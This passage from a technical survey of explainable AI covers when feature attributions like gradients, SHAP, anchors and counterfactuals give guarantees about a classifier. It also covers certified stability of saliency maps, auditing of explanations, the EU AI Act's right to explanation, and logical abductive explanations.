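3. Build a new function that equals the true model $f$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x_0$, equals $g$ beyond $\varepsilon$, and joins the two smoothly in between.

The new function has the same gradient as $f$ at $x_0$, so it belongs to $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. It also has the same outputs as $g$ at all $n$ inputs, so it matches the labels equally well. Because such a function can be constructed for every $g$ and every set of labels, the two classes have the same complexity.

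The same proof covers functions that stay within a fixed tolerance of a straight line. The function $t + 0.01\sin(1000t)$ stays within 0.01 of the line $t$, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. So being almost linear isn't enough to make a model's gradient informative. Limiting the size of the gradient isn't enough either, because the function can still reverse direction just past $x_0$.

### How a curvature bound turns a gradient into a certificate

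What helps is a limit on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose that for some constant $K$,

$$\|\nabla s(x) - \nabla s(y)\| \le K\,\|x - y\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$. For a twice-differentiable score $s$, this means that its curvature (the second derivative in any direction) is at most $K$ in size. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative about functions whose gradient and curvature are both bounded.

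The inequality behind their proof also gives a certificate for a single prediction. Let $\|\nabla s(x_0)\|$ be the length of the gradient at $x_0$, and move away from $x_0$ in a straight line. At the start, the score falls at a rate of at most $\|\nabla s(x_0)\|$ per unit of distance. After a distance $t$, the rate is at most $\|\nabla s(x_0)\| + Kt$. Adding this up over a distance $r$, we find that the score falls by at most

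$$\|\nabla s(x_0)\|\, r + \tfrac12 K r^2.$$

The class cannot change while this is smaller than the margin. With a margin of 1, a gradient of length 2 and $K = 4$, the condition is $2r + 2r^2 < 1$, so the class is safe up to a distance of about 0.37. The distance shrinks as the curvature bound gets weaker:

| Curvature bound $K$ | Certified distance (margin 1, gradient length 2) |
|---|---|
| 0 (linear model) | 0.5 |
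| 4 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 |
| none | 0 |

Without any bound on the curvature, the gradient certifies nothing, even when the margin is known.

The certified distance has to allow for the worst direction, but the gradient can be used to give stronger guarantees in other directions. If the input moves a distance $r$ at right angles to the gradient, the score falls by at most $2r^2$ in this example, so the class cannot change within a distance of 0.71. If the input moves along the gradient, the score rises by at least $2r - 2r^2$, which is positive for any distance below 1. If the gradient points along income, any raise smaller than 1 will therefore increase the applicant's score. The gradient alone guarantees an increase only for sufficiently small raises, without specifying how small.

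To prove that the gradient is informative, Günther and colleagues use a narrow cone around its direction, short enough that every function with the right output and gradient is above $f(x_0)$ throughout. The cone has positive volume, so there is some chance that all $n$ random inputs land in it and all the coins give −1. Fitting those labels requires low outputs, but no function in $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ goes below $f(x_0)$ in the cone. The mirror image $2f(x_0) - f(x)$ does, and it belongs to $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ because it has the right output at $x_0$ and obeys the same bounds. $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ therefore fits this sample better. On every other sample it does at least as well, because it contains $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$, so its average is strictly higher. A gradient of zero needs a slightly different argument with the same result.

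Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant, as for the threshold unit, gives a certified radius without using the gradient. In the example, the radius is 0.33 for a constant of 3 and 0.1 for a constant of 10. Whether this radius is larger than the one from the curvature bound depends on the two constants, but the applicant cannot learn from a Lipschitz constant which changes would help.

### Networks with kinks

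ReLU networks have no finite curvature bound across a kink, because the gradient jumps there. The network is linear up to the nearest kink, but the gradient doesn't show how far away the kink is. The Lipschitz certificate still applies to these networks.

A smooth activation function can avoid the problem. The softplus function $\ln(1 + e^{kt})/k$ approaches ReLU as $k$ grows, but its curvature at 0 is $k/4$, so the curvature bound grows as the approximation improves. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computes certificates from curvature bounds for trained networks with differentiable activations, and warns that deep networks trained without a curvature penalty can have large bounds and therefore small certificates. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, compute the bound layer by layer and penalize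 it during training. They demonstrated this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images.

The bound can be limited to a region around the input. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the curvature in a ball around the input to derive a minimum distance to a change of class. Günther and colleagues similarly propose publishing the gradient with two numbers, a radius $r$ and a constant $\delta$ that limits how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They call this a locally stable explanation and prove that it is informative about all differentiable functions with bounded gradients, whereas the gradient alone is not. The same idea can work for a ReLU network, with $\delta = 0$, if there are no kinks within the radius.

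In general, a stable attribution map supports no conclusion about the model. The gradient is an exception because it is the model's derivative, so a limit on how fast it changes is a bound on the model's curvature. But the bank has to establish the constant in that bound and the radius within which it holds, and the applicant has to believe the bank.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

SHAP's scores, unlike the gradient, depend on outputs far from the input, but Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is still uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. They use the common version of SHAP, in which the free features vary independently of the fixed ones. Its scores depend only on the model's average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$.

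When inputs come from a continuous distribution, a random input shares no feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can put each of the $n$ random inputs in a separate tiny box and give it any label, without changing the outputs that SHAP uses. This may shift the average slightly, but changing the tree's output in some other region can correct that. So every labelling of the random inputs is compatible with every possible set of SHAP scores.

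If trees are limited to a depth of $D$ questions, they have at most $2^D$ boxes, and SHAP becomes informative for large enough samples. By completeness, the scores and the prediction together determine the average output. Günther and colleagues construct labelled samples that a tree can fit only by using all its boxes. This restricts the tree's outputs elsewhere so much that its average output cannot match the one the SHAP scores require, so no tree with those scores can fit the labels.

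They prove similar results for two other kinds of explanation, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments", together with the rule's precision. The precision is the probability that a random input satisfying the rule gets the same class. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different class.

| Explanation | Uninformative about | Informative about |
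|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions with bounded gradient and curvature |
| SHAP | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | | trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | trees of any depth, continuous functions | trees of limited depth, Lipschitz functions (if its output is given) |
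| Nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth, continuous functions |

If the Lipschitz constant is 2 and the output at the counterfactual is −0.3, every input within 0.15 of the counterfactual also gets the negative class.

Two explanations in the table support conclusions about other inputs without any limit on the model's complexity. An anchor with precision 1 guarantees the same class throughout a box, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. The nearest counterfactual guarantees the original class throughout a ball around the original input, since no closer input has a different class. Practical counterfactual tools, however, find a nearby input with a different class without proving that it is the nearest, so they don't guarantee the class of closer inputs.

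### When the scores recover the model

In some classes of models, attributions reveal the function itself. If the model is linear, the prediction and gradient at one input determine its output everywhere:

$$f(x) = f(x_0) + \nabla f(x_0) \cdot (x - x_0).$$

For a linear model, Integrated Gradients reveals every weight if the input differs from the baseline in every feature, since dividing each feature's score by that difference gives its weight. More generally, the linear approximations that Han and colleagues compared can match a linear model exactly.

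In an additive model (a sum of one-feature functions), each SHAP score is the feature's contribution minus its average, so one explanation reveals one point on each feature's curve, and explanations of several inputs can be combined. Suppose a bank's model is additive and uses only income and debt:

| Applicant | Output | Score of income | Score of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
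| Ben | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

By completeness, the average output is $0.7 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.4$. We can calculate the outputs for other combinations of income and debt without running the model only if we know that income and debt don't interact. In that case, someone with Anna's income and Ben's debt gets exactly $0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.9$, and someone with Ben's income and Anna's debt gets 0.4. We can't establish that income and debt don't interact from the scores for two applicants.

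Even so, Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative about additive models whose one-feature functions are trees of unlimited depth, and that several uninformative explanations remain uninformative when combined. The example is consistent with these results because a random applicant from a continuous distribution has zero probability of having exactly Anna's income. In real data, such matches can be common because many applicants report the same round numbers.

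### Is lower complexity the right test of usefulness?

The example of Anna and Ben suggests that an explanation can fail the test and still be useful. Anchors are a clearer case. If an anchor has a precision of 99%, a random applicant who satisfies the rule has a 99% chance of getting the same class, which is useful to know. But the anchor is uninformative over trees of unlimited depth. For any $n$ applicants we draw and any labels we choose for them, some tree assigns those labels and still gives the anchor 99% precision, because it can isolate the exceptions in tiny boxes.

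The two results differ in when we choose the function. Rademacher complexity lets us choose it after seeing the sample, whereas the bank's model is fixed before the next applicant arrives. Similarly, we can calculate the model's average output from its SHAP scores and prediction, even for trees on which SHAP is uninformative. The negative theorems thus rule out conclusions about any given finite set of inputs, but not about averages or probabilities. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) aims for a probabilistic guarantee for linear explanations of black-box classifiers, one that holds at each input separately and not just on average over inputs.

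The test can also be too easy to pass, because any reduction in complexity counts. With a curvature bound of one million, the gradient is still informative, although in the earlier example it would certify a distance of only 0.0014. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that a practical standard would have to measure how much information an explanation provides. They note that others have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a useful bound need not rule out complex models.

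SHAP passes the test for shallow trees, but the proof uses only the sum of the scores, from which it obtains the average output. The same proof would work if a bank published its model's average output and no attributions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an applicant can learn anything about income from the score beside "income".

Günther and colleagues leave open what kind of information an explanation provides, so that their negative results don't depend on what the user wants to know. Bilodeau and colleagues instead evaluate a specific use through hypothesis tests. *Pando* (2026), a study of interpretability methods on models with planted decision rules, measures how much a method helps an evaluator predict the model's output on a fresh input. It also proves that a method doesn't improve these predictions if its result adds nothing to what the evaluator has already learned by querying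 the model. *Pando*'s measure seems closer to what a user needs, though the result depends on the distribution of fresh inputs and on what else the evaluator has seen.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, do measure information, but to study a different problem, which is how many runs of the model on masked inputs it takes to recover an explanation. They treat KernelSHAP and LIME as ways of sending a message over a noisy channel. The explanation is the message, and each run transmits a limited amount of information about it. They find that curvature in the model degrades the channel and can make detailed explanations impossible to recover, so it is a problem for computing these explanations as well as for using them.

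### Can outsiders check an explanation?

All the positive results assume that the explanation is correct. A bank that wants to appear fair may have reasons to adjust its explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether applicants could detect this by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive.

Here, an explanation is a region around the input together with a simple classifier that is supposed to agree with the model there. This definition covers anchors directly, and gradients and LIME with some interpretation. It does not cover SHAP, which specifies neither a region nor a classifier. Auditors receive a random sample of inputs with the model's decisions and explanations. They must estimate what share of the explanations are bad, meaning that the simple classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen fraction of the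 region.

To check an explanation, auditors need other people's decisions from inside its region, and if the regions are small there may be none. The difficulty of auditing therefore depends on the probability $\lambda$ that a random input falls in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of inputs required grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, and they give a method that succeeds with a number of about that order. With too few inputs, any auditing method will be wrong at least a third of the time for some model and explanations.

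In high dimensions, $\lambda$ can be tiny. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's example, inputs lie on three concentric spheres of nearly equal radius, and the model gives the middle sphere one class and the other two spheres the other class. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most a fraction $3^{1-d}$ of all inputs, where $d$ is the number of features. That fraction is one in 19,683 for 10 features and about one in 1.2 billion for 20. The example is artificial, but they expect explanations of images to be just as local. They think anchors for tabular data with few features can be auditable.

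Auditing is much easier with access to the model. By Hoeffding's inequality, an auditor who can run the model on about 740 random inputs from one region can estimate how often the explanation is wrong there to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of inputs needed does not depend on the number of features, but the auditor must be able to generate realistic inputs in the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that only a third party with more access to the model could audit explanations in high dimensions. Even then, a low error rate would be necessary but not sufficient for trusting the explanations.

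### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems significantly affect them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article does not prescribe a method for producing the explanation.

Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine current local explanation methods being appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, and believe this applies to the AI Act. They think a developer would at least have to assert that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. Bordt and von Luxburg, with Finck and Raidl, had already argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) against relying on such methods to meet legal duties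 when providers' interests conflict with those of the people receiving the explanations. The newer theorems also apply when a provider is honest and computes the explanation perfectly.

It is less clear whether the theorems settle the legal question. A court might decide that an applicant is entitled to an explanation of the decision about her, but not to predictions about other inputs. Günther and colleagues consider a similar objection, that explanations are only meant to give a rationale for one decision. They reply that the methods compute explanations from the model's behaviour at other inputs, and that nobody can formally judge a method by looking at each explanation in isolation. That is a good reason to test methods in this way, but it doesn't determine what the law requires. Günther and colleagues leave open whether explanations with added guarantees could be good enough for safety-critical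 uses or whether developers should abandon them.

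## What do certificates of stability for attribution maps guarantee?

Before anyone certified attribution maps, researchers tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared a trained network's map with the map they got after replacing the network's weights with random ones. They randomized the weights all at once, in a cascade through the layers, or one layer at a time. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes can't help anyone find a fault in what it learned. The gradient of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, which changes with the weights. But according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods were insensitive to the weights. One was Guided Backpropagation, a variant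 of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the outcome of the check depends on the data. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Researchers still use the check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new vision transformer.

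This test is easy to pass. A method that multiplied a network's weight matrices together and ignored the ReLUs would pass, because its map would change whenever any layer changed, but the map would be the same for every image. People with a motive can also make attributions look harmless, so a plausible map is weak evidence about a model.

Stability doesn't fill this gap by itself. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tracked max-sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. It stayed almost the same as more and more layers became random. Recent work goes further and proves stability, but the word covers three different claims:

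| What changes | What stays the same | What the claim is about |
|---|---|---|
| the input, slightly | the map | the attribution method |
| how many features the network sees | the predicted class | the model |
| the training run | the ranking of the features | the ranking |

### When the input changes slightly

Changes too small to see can alter an image's map a great deal without affecting the prediction. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels against such changes:

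1. Compute the map and mark the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
2. Do the same for many copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every value.
3. Certify a pixel as important if it is marked important in more than a share $\tau$ of the noisy copies, and as unimportant if the opposite holds. Otherwise abstain.

A certified pixel keeps its majority for every image within a Euclidean distance of

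$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With the default settings of $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is $0.15 \times 0.674$, or about 0.10.

The formula works because moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds overlap. If a pixel ranks in the top $K$% in a share $p$ of the old copies, then after the image moves a distance $d$, it still does so in a share of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$ of the new ones. If $p$ is 0.75, the bound falls to 0.63 at a distance of 0.05 and to one half at 0.10. At 0.10 the share may be barely above half, so a new run of the procedure could abstain. Cohen and colleagues proved the theorem for classifiers in 2019, and Anani and colleagues apply it by treating each pixel as a small classification problem. The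 proof doesn't depend on how a method computes its map, so it covers any attribution method. Because the shares are estimated from 100 noisy copies, the certificates hold with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

A radius of 0.10 is small for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values. If these values run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers a change of up to 0.10 in a single value, but only 0.00026 in each value if they all change by the same amount. That is about a fifteenth of one step on the usual 256-step scale.

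Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers, using 100 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection. Among maps at the level of input pixels, those from RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation had the most certified pixels. RISE covers random parts of the image and averages the masks, weighted by the network's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the layers by fixed rules. Maps from the gradient and Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels. For every method, coarser maps taken from the last layer that still has a spatial layout were more stable.

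### Why a constant map gets a perfect certificate

An uninformative map that never changes passes this test, and it also meets a Lipschitz condition on the attribution. Each pixel's share is 1, and $\Phi^{-1}(1)$ is infinite, so the certificate covers every possible image.

Something close to this happened in the experiments. At the last layer of ResNet-18, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation produced almost the same grid pattern every time and had some of the highest certification rates. Anani and colleagues then arranged four images of different classes in a two-by-two square and counted how many certified important pixels fell in the image of the class they were explaining. For these two methods, the result was no better than chance. Deleting the certified pixels sharply reduced the network's confidence, but Anani and colleagues suspect that removing pixels in a grid disrupts any image.

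Even a useful attribution map can stay the same when the prediction changes. For example, the threshold unit $2a + b + c - 2.5$ has the same gradient at every input, so $a$ always ranks first. A certificate of that ranking holds for perturbations of any size, including those that change the class.

The same thing happens with nonlinear networks. Suppose a network computes $u(2x_1 + x_2)$, where $u$ is any zigzag function without flat stretches. Away from the kinks, its gradient is $u'$ times (2,1). Ranking features by the absolute value of the gradient puts $x_1$ first whether the output is rising steeply, falling or about to reverse. A limit on how fast the full gradient changes would restrict the model's curvature, but keeping only the top $K$% discards the sizes and signs needed for that. A user can therefore learn from the certificate how the smoothed, thresholded map would look for nearby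 inputs, but not how the network would classify them.

### When the network sees more features

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, certify the predicted class instead. They give the network only the features that the map selects, with the others set to zero, and ask whether revealing more of the input could change the class. In one example, a vision transformer correctly classifies a goldfish from the quarter of the image with the highest SHAP scores, but revealing one more patch changes the prediction to an axolotl.

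They define four properties of a selected set of features:

- It is consistent if the network gives the same class for the selected features alone as for the full input.
- It is stable if the class stays the same whichever other features we reveal.
- It is incrementally stable with radius $r$ if the class stays the same when we reveal at most $r$ other features.
- It is decrementally stable with radius $r$ if the class stays the same when we start from the full input and hide at most $r$ unselected features.

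In the threshold unit at (1,1,1), the set $\{a, c\}$ is stable because fixing $a$ and $c$ guarantees the class whatever $b$ is. The set $\{a\}$ isn't even consistent, since its score is −0.5. The full set of features is trivially stable.

Checking stability directly is usually infeasible. With 64 patches and 16 of them selected, there are $2^{48}$ ways to reveal the rest, or about 281 trillion. Xue and colleagues therefore change the classifier. Their multiplicative smoothing runs the original network $h$ on many copies of the input, keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$ and sets it to zero otherwise, and averages the class probabilities:

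$$\tilde h(x) = \mathbb{E}_s\, h(x \odot s), \qquad \Pr[s_i = 1] = \lambda,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its entry in the mask $s$.

Revealing one more feature affects only the copies that keep it, which are a share $\lambda$ of the total. In each of those copies, a class probability can change by at most 1. So the average changes by at most $\lambda$, which is a Lipschitz bound with distance measured by the number of revealed features. For each new feature, the leading class can lose at most $\lambda$ and the runner-up can gain at most $\lambda$. The class therefore stays the same for up to

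$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda}$$

features, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes. For incremental stability we measure them on the selected features alone, and for decremental stability on the full input. If they are 0.9 and 0.1 and $\lambda = 1/8$, the formula gives 3.2, so we can reveal any three features.

The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so the radius can't exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. The maximum is one feature for $\lambda = 1/2$, two for 1/4 and four for 1/8. A larger radius requires hiding more of the image. With $\lambda = 1/8$ and an image of 64 patches, the original network receives an average of 8 patches when we evaluate the full image, and only 2 when we evaluate a selection of 16.

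The proof doesn't require the random choices for different features to be independent, so Xue and colleagues construct 64 linked masks, with each feature kept in exactly the required fraction of them. They average over all 64 masks, which avoids sampling error, so the guarantee holds with certainty.

They tested the certificates on 2,000 ImageNet images, using a vision transformer and selecting the features with the top quarter of SHAP scores. The decremental radii were larger than the incremental ones, as expected, because the network receives so little of the selected set. On 250 images they also searched for changes to the mask that would alter the class, and often found none even when changing up to half of the patches. This suggests that the certified radii are conservative, although a failed search doesn't prove stability. Accuracy fell as $\lambda$ decreased, especially for ResNet50,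 an older convolutional network.

This is the only one of the three kinds of stability that directly constrains a model's output on other inputs. But the model is the smoothed classifier, so a bank that uses the original network for its decisions can't apply the certificate to them. The certificate also covers only inputs where each unselected feature either has its present value or is zero. Suppose a score depends on an unselected feature $b$ as $|2b - 1| - 0.5$, which a small ReLU network can compute. The score is 0.5 at both $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, so revealing $b$ doesn't change the class, but at $b = ½$ the score is −0.5 and the class changes. A logical explanation has to rule out class changes at such intermediate values as well.

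### Estimating stability from samples

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid the need for smoothing by asking how often the class stays the same. They define the stability rate $\tau_r$ as the probability that the class is unchanged after revealing a set of at most $r$ further features, chosen uniformly from all such sets. To estimate it, they sample $N$ sets, run the network on each and count how often it returns the same class. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

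$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, this is $\ln(20)/0.02 = 149.8$, so 150 samples are enough. An error of 0.05 takes 600 samples, and an error of 0.01 takes about 15,000. As in the audit of a single region, the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the number of features.

Jin and colleagues use a similar test for incremental stability, which they call hard stability. If all $N$ sampled sets keep the class and $N \ge \ln\delta / \ln(1-\varepsilon)$, then with confidence $1 - \delta$ at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all the sets change the class. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this takes 22 samples. However, passing the test doesn't prove hard stability, which allows no exceptions.

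An explanation can have a high stability rate even when revealing one particular patch always changes the class. In the image experiments, each input has 196 patches and the explanation selects 49, leaving 147. There are about 19.2 million ways to reveal at most four of these. Suppose one of the 147 patches changes the class whenever it is revealed. Only 2.7% of the sets contain it, so the stability rate is still 97.3% if all the other sets keep the class. A test that samples 22 sets at random would include no set with that patch about 55% of the time.

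For very small radii, we can try every set of patches. There are 10,879 ways to reveal at most two of the 147 patches, so running the original network once for each proves or disproves its incremental stability with radius 2. Allowing three patches raises the number of runs to about 530,000.

Jin and colleagues describe their certificates as stronger than those Xue and colleagues get from multiplicative smoothing. Jin and colleagues' certificates do remain informative at much larger radii, but unlike the smoothing certificates, they allow exceptions. A probable statement about the network a company uses may still be more useful than a certain statement about a smoothed, less accurate version.

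In Jin and colleagues' experiments on 2,000 ImageNet images, features selected by LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those selected by gradient-based methods, and every method did better than random selection. For RoBERTa, a language model that they tested on tweets, differences between the methods were less clear. Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often made predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy. They also prove that smoothing improves a lower bound on the stability rate from $1 - c$ to $1 - \lambda c$, though this doesn't show that the rate itself always rises.

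### When the model is retrained

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can rank the features differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can avoid this problem if three requirements all have to hold:

- The ranking is faithful, meaning that it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ the higher score.
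- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete, meaning that it decides every pair of features. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.

The theorem assumes that, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores $j$ above $k$ and another that scores $k$ above $j$. No single ranking can be faithful to both models, because it would have to put $j$ above $k$ and $k$ above $j$.

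The argument doesn't use the requirement that a ranking decide every pair of features. That requirement matters only if we weaken faithfulness so that a ranking may leave features tied but may not reverse a model's order, because ties would then avoid the contradiction. Caraker and colleagues say they have verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The argument is short enough to check by hand, so the important question is whether models with opposite rankings exist.

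Caraker and colleagues prove that, under a symmetry condition, models with the same expected error can rank two features $j$ and $k$ in opposite orders. The condition is that swapping $j$ and $k$ leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, and that swapping these two inputs of any allowed model gives another allowed model. Swapping the inputs of a model that scores $j$ above $k$ then gives a model that has the same expected error and scores $k$ above $j$. This step doesn't require the features to be correlated, but correlation lets a model shift weight between them with little increase in error. In a linear regression with a correlation of 0.98, a given increase in error allows a shift about seven times as large as with uncorrelated features.

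Suppose two features are exact copies of each other in the data. One network outputs $x_1$ and another outputs $x_2$. They give the same answers on all real inputs, so they fit the training data equally well. At (1,1), with a zero baseline, the first has attribution scores (1,0) and the second has (0,1). Both maps are correct, because the networks respond differently when we change only one feature.

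Caraker and colleagues prove the impossibility for neural networks only by assuming that training produces a dominant feature in each correlated group. They also measured the effect by training 20 small networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and comparing the networks' average absolute SHAP scores. Of the 435 pairs of features, 87% had a flip rate above 10%, where 50% would be chance. To see how much of this came from approximation errors in SHAP, they kept one network fixed and recomputed its scores with different random background samples. Only 11% of the pairs were then unstable, or 4% with larger samples, so most of the instability came from retraining.

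Correlated features can still have a stable ranking. In a set of loan applications, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was always stable because age contributed about three times as much.

The theorem concerns average importance over a dataset, but the same proof applies to the scores for a single prediction. In a simulated lending system with five correlated income features, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models based on decision trees. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model the explanation came from.

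They recommend averaging the scores over many retrained models and reporting features as tied when the average can't separate them. With 25 models, this reduced the flip rate on synthetic data from 16–19% to 3–4%. The average describes what training tends to produce, which may be what a scientist studying the data wants to know, but it can mislead the loan applicant. If the bank uses the network that outputs $x_1$, the average could give both copied features equal scores, even though changing $x_2$ wouldn't affect her application.

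## What does a logical explanation guarantee?

A logical explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the predicted class. Unlike the smoothing certificates, this guarantee holds for all values the other features can take.

### The definitions

Let $v$ be the input we want to explain, $N$ the set of its features, $\mathbb F$ the set of all possible inputs and $\kappa(x)$ the class that the model gives to $x$. A set of features $S$ is a weak abductive explanation of the prediction if

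$$\forall x \in \mathbb F:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

In other words, if any possible input has the same values as $v$ on all the features in $S$, the model gives it the same class as $v$. The full set $N$ always meets this condition. An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a weak abductive explanation that stops being sufficient if we remove any of its features.

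A set of features $Y$ is a weak contrastive explanation if

$$\exists x \in \mathbb F:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in N \setminus Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq \kappa(v).$$

This means that at least one possible input matches $v$ on every feature outside $Y$ but gets a different class, so changing only features in $Y$ can change the prediction. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a weak CXp with no proper subset that also allows such a change.

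We can show that $Y$ is a weak contrastive explanation with a single input that the model assigns to a different class, and anyone can check this by running the model once. To show that $S$ is sufficient, we need a proof that covers every input that matches it, and there may be infinitely many.

A set of features $S$ is a weak abductive explanation exactly when the remaining features, $N \setminus S$, are not a weak contrastive explanation. This is because $S$ is insufficient exactly when some input matches $v$ on $S$ but gets a different class, and such an input can differ from $v$ only in features outside $S$.

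The threshold unit with the score $2a + b + c - 2.5$ takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and makes a positive prediction at (1,1,1). There are only eight sets of features to check as explanations of that prediction. For each set, it is enough to check the case where all the features outside the set are 0, because that gives the lowest score.

| Fixed at 1 | Free | Lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
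| none | $a, b, c$ | −2.5 | $\{a,b,c\}$ is a weak CXp |
| $a$ | $b, c$ | −0.5 | $\{b,c\}$ is a CXp |
| $b$ | $a, c$ | −1.5 | $\{a,c\}$ is a weak CXp |
| $c$ | $a, b$ | −1.5 | $\{a,b\}$ is a weak CXp |
| $a, b$ | $c$ | 0.5 | $\{a,b\}$ is an AXp |
| $a, c$ | $b$ | 0.5 | $\{a,c\}$ is an AXp |
| $b, c$ | $a$ | −0.5 | $\{a\}$ is a CXp |
| $a, b, c$ | none | 1.5 | $\{a,b,c\}$ is a weak AXp |

The prediction therefore has two abductive explanations, $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$, and two contrastive ones, $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$. The explanations are the same if the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, since the score is still lowest when the free features are 0.

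### One idea under three names

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) starts from the observation that a yes/no classifier with discrete features defines a logical function, however it computes its answers. An implicant of a class is a combination of feature values that guarantees the class, and it is prime if dropping any of those values removes the guarantee. The threshold unit's positive class has the prime implicants "$a = 1$ and $b = 1$" and "$a = 1$ and $c = 1$", and its negative class has "$a = 0$" and "$b = 0$ and $c = 0$".

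Shih and colleagues defined a PI-explanation as a prime implicant of the predicted class that matches the input. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) points out that being a prime implicant is a property of the whole classifier, and that the explanation is local only because it must also match the input. At (1,0,1), for example, the prime implicant with $b = 1$ no longer matches, so $\{a,c\}$ is the only explanation.

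Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (preprint November 2018, published 2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, reached the same definition from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. In logic-based abduction, the hypotheses must be consistent with a background theory and, together with it, entail the observation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) explains how this applies to a classifier. The theory is a logical description of the model, each hypothesis has the form "feature $i$ has the value $v_i$", and the observation is the predicted class.

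The hypotheses are always consistent with the theory because $v$ satisfies all of them, so only entailment, the first formula above, remains to be checked. A minimal set of hypotheses that entails the class is also a prime implicant that matches $v$, so the two definitions are equivalent. The abductive definition extends easily beyond yes/no features. For neural networks, *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses the same definition with features that can take any real value in an interval.

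*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons". "Abductive explanation" has become the more widely used term, according to *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026).

### Compiling the model or querying a solver

Shih and colleagues compile the classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that tests one feature at a time and always gives the same output as the classifier. They do this for a model that predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 yes/no votes. The diagram has 630 nodes and covers all 65,536 possible voting records. Algorithms can then find the prime implicants that match any given record from the diagram alone.

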